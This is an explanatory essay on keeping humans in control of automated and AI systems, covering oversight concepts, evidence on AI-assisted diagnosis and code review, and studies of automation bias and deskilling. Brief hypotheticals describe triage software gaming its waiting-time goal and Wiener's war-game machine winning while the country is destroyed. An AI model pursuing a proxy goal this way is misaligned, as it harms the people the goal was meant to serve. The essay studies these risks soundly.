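# Keeping humans in control of increasingly capable technology while using it to solve large problems

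## What does it mean for people to be in control of a technology?

People control a technology when they can decide what it is for, see what it is doing, and change or stop it when it goes wrong. The subject used to be studied mostly by engineers, who had to decide how much of the operation of a vehicle or factory to leave to a computer. Machines are now also used to diagnose illness, award benefits, hire people and fight wars, often so fast that people have little time to check what the machines are doing. Lawyers and philosophers have therefore begun to study control too, and researchers in these fields do not all mean the same thing by it.

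A hospital might use software to rank the people waiting in its emergency department. The program would score each patient's urgency from their age, pulse, blood pressure and complaint, then sort the list by score. Babylon Health supplied a similar tool, a symptom checker, to a British NHS service. The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recounts how a healthcare regulator raised concerns in 2018 that the checker had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks.

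Suppose a hospital uses software to rank patients on a list. If a nurse has to confirm each patient's place before it takes effect, that nurse is a human in the loop. If the list updates automatically, but a senior nurse watches it and can move a patient up when the ranking looks wrong, that nurse is a human on the loop. The hospital's directors never change the list themselves, but they chose to buy the software, restricted it to adult patients, and can stop using it. Their position is usually called "human in command", which means that people decide whether, where and for what purpose to use a system.

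A hospital could fill all of these posts and still have nobody in control. The nurse in the loop may confirm two hundred rankings a shift without reading them, and the directors may never have asked how often the software errs. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it ran by itself when operators rely that heavily on its recommendations, even if a person formally makes the decision. Human oversight means that people monitor a system while it is in use and have the power to intervene. Meaningful human control also requires that people have enough understanding, time and authority to change the outcome and answer for it.

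### Wiener's warning

Time is the easiest part of that definition to overlook. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, based an argument on it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*. He disputed the view that a machine's makers can always change its course because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in. His counterexample was a checkers-playing program that kept a record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

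Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but that understanding may come too late. A machine can escape its users' control without being cleverer than they are if it finishes before they have worked out what it is doing. He pictured a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could presumably have stopped the line at any time in those months, but he lacked the information to know that he should. Wiener compared this kind of failure to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

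Something similar could happen in the hospital if the directors ask the software for the shortest average wait. It could meet that goal by moving up patients with sprained ankles, who take ten minutes each, while a man with vague abdominal pain keeps waiting. Nothing would have malfunctioned, any nurse could have intervened, and the only number on the directors' screen would be improving. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interrupt a fast and irrevocable process, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

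Control depends largely on whether people can notice a problem, understand it and act before it causes harm. A bad ranking will usually do little harm if a nurse spots it within five minutes, but it may have killed someone by the time of the monthly review.

### Levels of automation

Engineers approached control differently, by asking how much of a job to hand over to a computer. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing the whole job. At level 5 the computer proposes an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6 it carries out the action unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 the computer chooses and acts alone.

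An experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same years illustrates the middle of the scale. An operator recorded a routine for taking a nut off a bolt, started it, and could take back control by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

In the emergency department, the nurse is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. The difference matters on a busy night, when she may have to leave the screen for a cardiac arrest. A level 5 list then stays unchanged until she returns, while a level 6 list keeps updating without her.

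A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. One hospital might use monitors to collect every reading and software to calculate every score, but let the nurse decide the order of treatment. Another might have nurses type in all the readings and let the software decide the order. Both are partly automated, but mistakes would enter at different points. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a nurse who used to examine patients might now check a list instead.

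In a reply to David Kaber, who wants to repair the levels, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such scales predict much or are useful for designing highly automated systems. Their doubt seems fair when it comes to control. If a system runs at level 5, the nurse must approve each ranking, but the scale doesn't measure whether she knows enough to refuse one.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people control an action if the process behind it would respond to strong reasons against it, and if the process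 is their own. A phobia can stop a person from responding to such reasons, and brainwashing can make the process not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, so the same conditions apply to it.

Their first condition is tracking. The system, including the people who operate it, has to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system can produce good results by responding to the wrong thing, so good results are not enough. One of their examples is an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

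The hospital's software might likewise have learned that patients who arrive by ambulance are sicker, which is true on average. It would then rank a woman who walks in with a heart attack too low, and unless a nurse caught the error, the ranking would no longer track its purpose, which is to treat the sickest patients first. Tracking would fail in a different way if the doctors decided to give priority to frail old people during a heatwave but the software kept ranking patients as before.

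Tracing, the other condition, requires at least one person among those who design, deploy or use the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case in which no one has both kinds of understanding. The programmers know the machine's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the machine can do.

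The same split could occur in the hospital. The supplier's engineers might know that their data included few pregnant women but assume that doctors will use their judgement. Meanwhile, doctors who know they are responsible for their patients might assume that the software works for everybody. Tracing would then fail even though everyone involved is honest and competent. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to computerised decision support, discusses the same two conditions for clinical tools.

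This account does not require anyone to approve each ranking, or even watch, provided that designers, doctors or lawmakers have shaped the system so that it follows the relevant reasons and somebody satisfies the tracing condition. Control also does not guarantee decent behaviour. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has that weapon under meaningful human control and is culpable for the result. The same would be largely true of hospital directors who had the software rank rich patients first, understood what they had done and accepted that they must answer for it.

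Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be human, but their definition does not settle whose reasons count. This is a weakness, because two people could agree on every fact about the software and still disagree about whether it is under control if one considers the patients' reasons and the other the directors'.

### What an overseer needs

Most hospitals would still want somebody watching the list. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* cautions that involving a person does not guarantee that the person is effective, particularly when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what would make such a person effective. Starting from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, they arrive at four conditions.

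An overseer needs causal power, meaning the power to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to offer this power. The nurse would have one if she could move a patient to the top of the list but the software moved him back down a minute later. Committees can lack causal power too. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

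Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough, though not necessarily everything, about the situation in which she has to decide. The nurse has to recognise which patient is at risk, know roughly what the score leaves out, and know which intervention would help. She learns little of this from a bare rank, which may even mislead her, since people who see a machine's answer first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. One remedy Sterz and colleagues discuss is to show the overseer the output only after she has formed her own view.

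Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the options open to her and follow through. Lack of sleep or boredom can destroy it. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander, oversight of the fleet becomes ineffective, however good the controls are. A night shift in front of a list that is almost always right might affect the nurse in the same way.

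She must also have fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. Conflicting duties are probably a more common obstacle to this than ill will. A nurse whose managers judge her on waiting times has a motive to leave patients with sprained ankles where they are in the queue. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can help or hurt. A nurse who must file a report each time she overrules the software may pay closer attention, or she may stop overruling it.

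The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so for Sterz and colleagues, effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A hospital therefore cannot fairly blame a nurse whose only option was a pseudo-option. People seem to feel this themselves. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. These reported feelings do not establish who was responsible, but they are relevant to tracing, which requires someone who recognises that they are answerable for the outcome.

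Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, which depends on the setting. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops on designing oversight work, has already applied their conditions to job design, connecting them with mastery and a sense that one's contribution is meaningful. It suggests that satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, though designers may not be able to stop an overseer who means harm.

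The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same emergency department. The software might rank patients well, and a senior doctor might understand its limits and take responsibility for it, while the nurse at the screen is too tired to read. Tracking and tracing may both hold, since neither depends on the nurse, but her oversight is ineffective on all but the most generous reading. The arrangement works until a kind of patient arrives that nobody foresaw, and then only the tired nurse could notice the problem in time.

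### One system and humanity's future

All six conditions concern a particular system and the people around it. Whether humanity keeps authority over its own future is a separate question, and neither kind of control guarantees the other.

Suppose every hospital in a country meets all six conditions, so each nurse can overrule her triage list and each board can explain and defend its hospital's list. Over twenty years, nursing schools stop teaching triage without software, and insurers refuse to cover hospitals that do it by hand. People still control every list, but the country can no longer choose to run its emergency departments differently, and nobody decided to give up that choice. Society can lose authority in this way even if no machine fails. It can also lack authority from the start, if a small group controls every system perfectly and everyone else has no say.

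In the more familiar reverse case, the software sends the wrong patients to the back of the queue one night, the override fails, and people die before anyone can stop it. The hospital has lost control of the system, but the public still has courts, inspectors and a legislature, and can ban the product the next week. Wiener's example is similar, since the excess bottles ruin the factory owner but not everyone else.

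Wiener wrote about both problems. He recalled the nineteenth-century writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take over control of mankind, and he thought the danger grew as machines became more capable. Masters want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but the two do not go together. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman owner. He also described how a single learning machine, trained on war games and then put in charge of launching real weapons, might win on points by the rules of the game while the country it was defending was destroyed.

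## What is gained by letting machines do more of the work?

People accept the risks Wiener described because a machine can sometimes do a job better than they can, or do far more of it. The apparent gain depends on who measured it and what they compared the machine with. In medical diagnosis, for example, Microsoft has published two rounds of results for the same system, and the doctors did noticeably better in the second.

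### Diagnosing difficult cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects them for difficulty and teaching value. MAI-DxO runs on top of an existing language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and makes it play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third argues for cheaper tests.

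The exercise imitates how a doctor learns about a patient bit by bit. It opens with two or three sentences about the patient, and the doctor or the machine then asks questions and orders tests. A second AI model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the file has no result for a test, that model invents a plausible one. A third model grades the final diagnosis, and physicians who graded a sample mostly agreed with its grades.

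In its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO got 85.5% of the cases right, while the doctors averaged 19.9%. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), described this as more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. Mustafa Suleyman (2025) went further in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, his case for powerful AI that stays within limits and under human control, writing that doctors "max out at about 20%". That figure was the doctors' average, and the best of them reached 41%.

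The 21 doctors also worked under unusual conditions. All were generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly because the published answers were online. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would normally look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The comparison therefore measured how well generalists work alone and from memory on cases that almost anyone would find difficult.

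Reaching 85.5% accuracy also took more expensive testing, an estimated $7,184 per case compared with $2,963 for the doctors. A cheaper setting scored 79.9% at about $2,400 per case, which is arguably more impressive because it was both more accurate and less expensive than the doctors.

The journal *Science* published a peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026, and this time some doctors could consult textbooks and websites. Those doctors scored 36.1% against 83.2% for MAI-DxO, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas* reports that doctors without these materials scored about 22%, so access to them closed a bit less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO.

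The new version added 325 emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. These cases are closer to those at the hospital with the triage list, but they still exclude most of the patients in its waiting room. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the records cover only patients whom the hospital later admitted and who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the listed diagnosis in 13, so some of the diagnoses in the other records are probably wrong too.

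The journal cases also leave out patients with nothing seriously wrong, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. This matters for everyday use because a system good at spotting rare diseases might also diagnose them in people with indigestion and send those people for biopsies.

None of these tests involved a live patient. Microsoft built the system and ran the comparison itself, and peer reviewers don't normally repeat an experiment. The company has announced a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system directly, but Libnanews reports no results from it yet. Suleyman nevertheless expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). MAI-DxO is probably better than a generalist at solving a hard case from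 a written file, but it is still unknown whether it would make patients healthier.

### When people can't read it all

Evidence from software has a different strength, because software companies already use AI in daily production. To change a shared program, a programmer submits a proposed change called a pull request. A colleague normally reads it before it takes effect, and so serves as a human in the loop.

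In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The data are private, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

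At the company studied by He and colleagues, output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level. AI may not have caused all of that rise, because other things at the company changed too. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated that output was 1.46 times as high after adoption. Using two other methods, they estimated an average effect of only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these two methods understate a gain that grows with use.

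The biggest change was in checking the work. The engineers do not seem to have hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request got larger.

| Measure, from He and colleagues | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
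| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged into the shared code | 91% | 85% |

The company's volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment. People reviewed more changes than before, but if the share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, the number without human review grew about ninefold.

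Coarse measures of quality have held up so far. He and colleagues treat the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. One reading is that human reviewers had not been catching many serious errors, so the company lost little by reading less. But programmers can only undo faults they notice, and fewer people were now looking. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, so the measures can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

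Code review also teaches programmers how the code works. They need this knowledge to meet Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access, which requires knowing enough to judge what a system is doing. A team could keep full power to reject changes while gradually losing the understanding it needs to decide which ones to reject.

This was one company with generous AI budgets. Evidence from open-source software, whose code anyone can read, is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source collections of code, mostly from AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, and the review rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific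 users account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code had theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members.

### From code to finished products

A merged change is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to see how much of the extra work reached users. They had access to internal data from Microsoft, which sells some of the AI tools studied, and compared each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier.

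Developers who used every generation of tool, including agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits, the small bundles of changes that programmers save as they go. These developers worked on about 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, or finished versions for people to use. The 30% does not include any contribution from unattended agents, which cannot publish releases themselves.

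Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither can easily stand in for the other. A simplified version of their model shows what that implies. If A is the work that AI supplies, H is the human effort that has to follow it, and the two count equally, finished output is

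$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If AI work (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 26%, and even unlimited AI work would add almost nothing more. To raise output further, an organisation must add human effort or reduce the amount it needs. The company that He and colleagues studied did some of both, but mostly reduced the need for human effort by handing reviewing to machines.

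Human review can't explain the whole drop from 180% to 30%, though. With early autocomplete tools, which suggest code as the programmer types, lines of code rose by 228% but commits rose by only 36%. That part of the loss happened before any colleague had a pull request to review. Some of the extra lines may have been padding, and developers may have thrown others away. Abolishing code review also wouldn't remove every bottleneck. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, quotes Demirer as saying that some are technical and mechanical tasks that AI does badly, so people have to finish them.

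Releasing more apps does not guarantee a benefit. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the data were not enough to tell which.

### Delays that less checking would not shorten

The two kinds of delay differ in whether they would remain if everybody trusted the machine completely. The software company's review queue would disappear, but much of the waiting in medicine and energy would remain.

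Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and has a stake in how fast AI's benefits arrive. He expects AI to send many more drug candidates into that process, and he worries more that regulators will slow them down than that they will miss their dangers. This forecast is weaker evidence than a completed trial of a drug that AI helped design.

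Suppose that finding a promising drug takes three years and testing and approving it takes another seven and a half. An AI system that found the drug overnight would shorten the total by less than a third. Some of the remaining time goes to human checking, such as officials reading the evidence, which more staff or better tools could shorten. Much of the rest is spent waiting for the drug's effects on the body to appear. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, researchers have to wait five years, however much they trust the software that designed it.

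Amodei suggests ways to shorten drug testing. Drugs with larger effects need smaller trials, which would save time without weakening any safeguard. He also wants regulators to set standards for accepting AI simulations in place of certain animal tests, or statistical models in place of some patients in a control group. Those changes could save years if the simulations and models are accurate, but someone would first have to check them against real animals and patients.

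The energy gains that AI companies describe are also mostly promises. Suleyman predicts cheap and abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, with AI playing a big part. Even if AI designs a much better battery, someone has to finance and build the factory, and a government may spend years deciding where new power lines can go. Removing the engineer who checks the battery design would save perhaps a few weeks, which would not be worth it if the batteries caught fire.

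### The cost of refusing

Since oversight causes only some of the delay, loosening it will often help less than its critics hope. But when human attention is the bottleneck, requiring more of it can hurt people.

A hospital that buys a bad diagnostic tool will eventually have incident reports, angry families and perhaps a lawsuit. If it turns down a good one, the refusal appears harmless because the patients whose illnesses the tool would have caught never learn of it. Out of 1,000 cases as hard as those in the *Science* study, the doctors with reference materials would diagnose 361 correctly and MAI-DxO 832. If even a tenth of that difference held in a real clinic, refusing the system would leave 47 people per thousand with an avoidable wrong diagnosis. Nori and colleagues think the gains could matter most in remote and poorly equipped places, where patients may otherwise have no specialist.

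This argument is easy to abuse, because the people who sell a system are usually the ones who estimate what would be lost by refusing it. The concerns about Babylon's symptom checker give a hospital reason to want more than the seller's word. For MAI-DxO, waiting for the results from Boston seems reasonable. A hospital that waits loses some correct diagnoses, but it avoids exposing patients to false positives that nobody has yet measured.

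Suppose those results turn out well and a rural clinic starts using the system. The amount of review a task gets should depend on how much harm an error would do, but the clinic's managers choose maximum control and have its only doctor work through every case from scratch. The doctors in the 2025 study took just under 12 minutes per case, so she could check about 40 in an eight-hour day. If 200 people need a diagnosis that day, her review might protect 40 of them from the machine's mistakes, but the other 160 would go home undiagnosed.

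## Do human overseers catch a machine's mistakes?

The rural doctor who reviews forty cases a day protects those patients only if she notices when the machine is wrong. People catch some of a machine's mistakes, but in experiments they have also missed errors they would probably have caught without it. How well they catch mistakes depends largely on how good they are at the task and on whether they ever find out if they or the machine was right.

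### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why overseeing a machine is harder than it looks. She argued that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, but can only automate tasks that someone knows how to specify. The operator does the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

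Taking over from an automatic system demands more skill than running the plant by hand used to, because the operator has to step in just when something unusual has gone wrong. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has only watched the controls for years may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

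The operator also lacks a sense of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm has to act before developing that feel.

Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, a person can't check those decisions one by one and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

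Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. She also reported a concern that the automation of her day relied on operators who had gained their skills by running plants manually, and that their successors would not have those skills. Some operators were unwilling to give up those skills. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process back to manual.

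The crash of Air France flight 447 followed much of this pattern. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot switched itself off, as designed, and left two copilots in charge of an aircraft that could still fly. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died.

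According to the French investigators' final report, published in 2012, the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable speed readings there. The captain had been resting and returned about a minute and a half into the emergency. As the aircraft fell, he had to work out what had happened. The stall warning made this harder because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to a stall. Bainbridge had described a similar problem, in which an operator who is out of practice cannot tell whether a bad reading comes from a fault in the system or from his own mistake.

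This accident shows that a crew can fail to take over even when the autopilot has worked as designed. But one accident with several causes can't prove a general theory, and this one doesn't show that airliners would be safer without autopilots.

### Three ways to miss a mistake

A person can miss a machine's mistake through automation bias, loss of vigilance or loss of skill. Automation bias affects people who are paying attention. Even on her first day with triage software, a nurse may read a patient's notes, see that the software has ranked him low priority, and give his chest pain less weight than she otherwise would.

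A bored nurse grows less vigilant over a shift, until she no longer opens the patients' notes. A break or a change of task may restore her attention.

Loss of skill usually takes longer to develop, and it is cured by practice rather than rest. The nurse opens the notes and suspects that the ranking is wrong, but she can't decide whether it is because she has assessed few patients by herself in the past year.

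All three can contribute to the same failure, but experiments can partly separate them. Researchers usually measure automation bias by giving attentive people wrong suggestions, and they test for loss of skill by taking the machine away.

### When the suggestion is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on the BI-RADS scale, the standard measure of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

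| Radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cautions against applying these figures to hospitals. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The experiment also compared good suggestions with bad ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms unaided.

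A smaller experiment that Sánchez reviews did include unaided reading. Ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they read alone but only 39% when they used the AI. They may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. This result is more worrying than the one with wrong suggestions, because an overseer has nothing to disagree with when the machine marks nothing.

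Expertise gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without the AI. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so a larger test might show that the AI sways experts too.

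Some of this also happens when the advice comes from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. A second human checker at a hospital may therefore repeat the first one's mistakes after seeing the first one's answer.

### When the machine is switched off

Doctors use colonoscopies to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

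Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used this measure to look for loss of skill. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but it was off on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that doctors performed without it in the three months afterwards. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

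Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such a system become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be a loss of attention as much as of skill, and it seems likelier than experienced doctors forgetting within three months how to recognize an adenoma.

An observational study like this can't establish that the AI caused the drop, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, nearly twice as many as before. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they do most of the searching.

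The drop was also very uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. By those figures, the five women account for about two-thirds of the drop. Their earlier results may have been unusually good, in which case some decline was likely anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility about the centres that started with the highest rates.

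The results with the AI switched on are hard to explain by lost skill alone. Earlier randomised trials had found that such AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. In the Polish centres, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, no better than the 28.4% before it was introduced. The doctors may have slackened so much that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first kind of explanation and conclude that the randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, if the doctors in them did worse than usual when it was off.

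Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in comments published with Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The seven inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors, the last figure did not differ significantly from the first. The inexperienced doctors therefore showed no loss of skill, but they also had less skill to lose than the Polish veterans.

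### Does a person improve on the machine?

An overseer who misses many mistakes could still be worth having if the ones she catches outweigh the ones she adds. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for this net effect in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the result as an effect size called Hedges' g, which is roughly

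$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{pair}} - \max(\bar{x}_{\text{person}},\ \bar{x}_{\text{AI}})}{s}$$

Here x̄ is average performance and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much performance varies. A negative g means the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

On average, pairs of a person and an AI performed worse than the stronger of the two alone, with a difference of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, so the AI usually helped the person. But an organisation that cared only about measured performance would, on average, have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

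The average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Pairs outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the collection used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

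A little algebra shows why a strong machine is hard to improve on. Let a be the share of cases that the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the person spoils by overruling them. The accuracy of the pair is then

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

Suppose a machine is right a fraction a of the time, and a human overseer corrects a fraction c of its errors but spoils a fraction f of its right answers. She improves the results only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). With a machine that is right 73% of the time, she has to correct errors at more than 2.7 times the rate at which she spoils right answers. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, she has to correct them at more than 99 times that rate. An overseer who corrects half of that machine's errors will still make the results worse if she spoils more than about one right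 answer in 200.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, as accuracy scores do. A nurse who moves ten patients up the list unnecessarily and saves one from a fatal delay makes the ranking less accurate, but most hospitals would still want her to review it.

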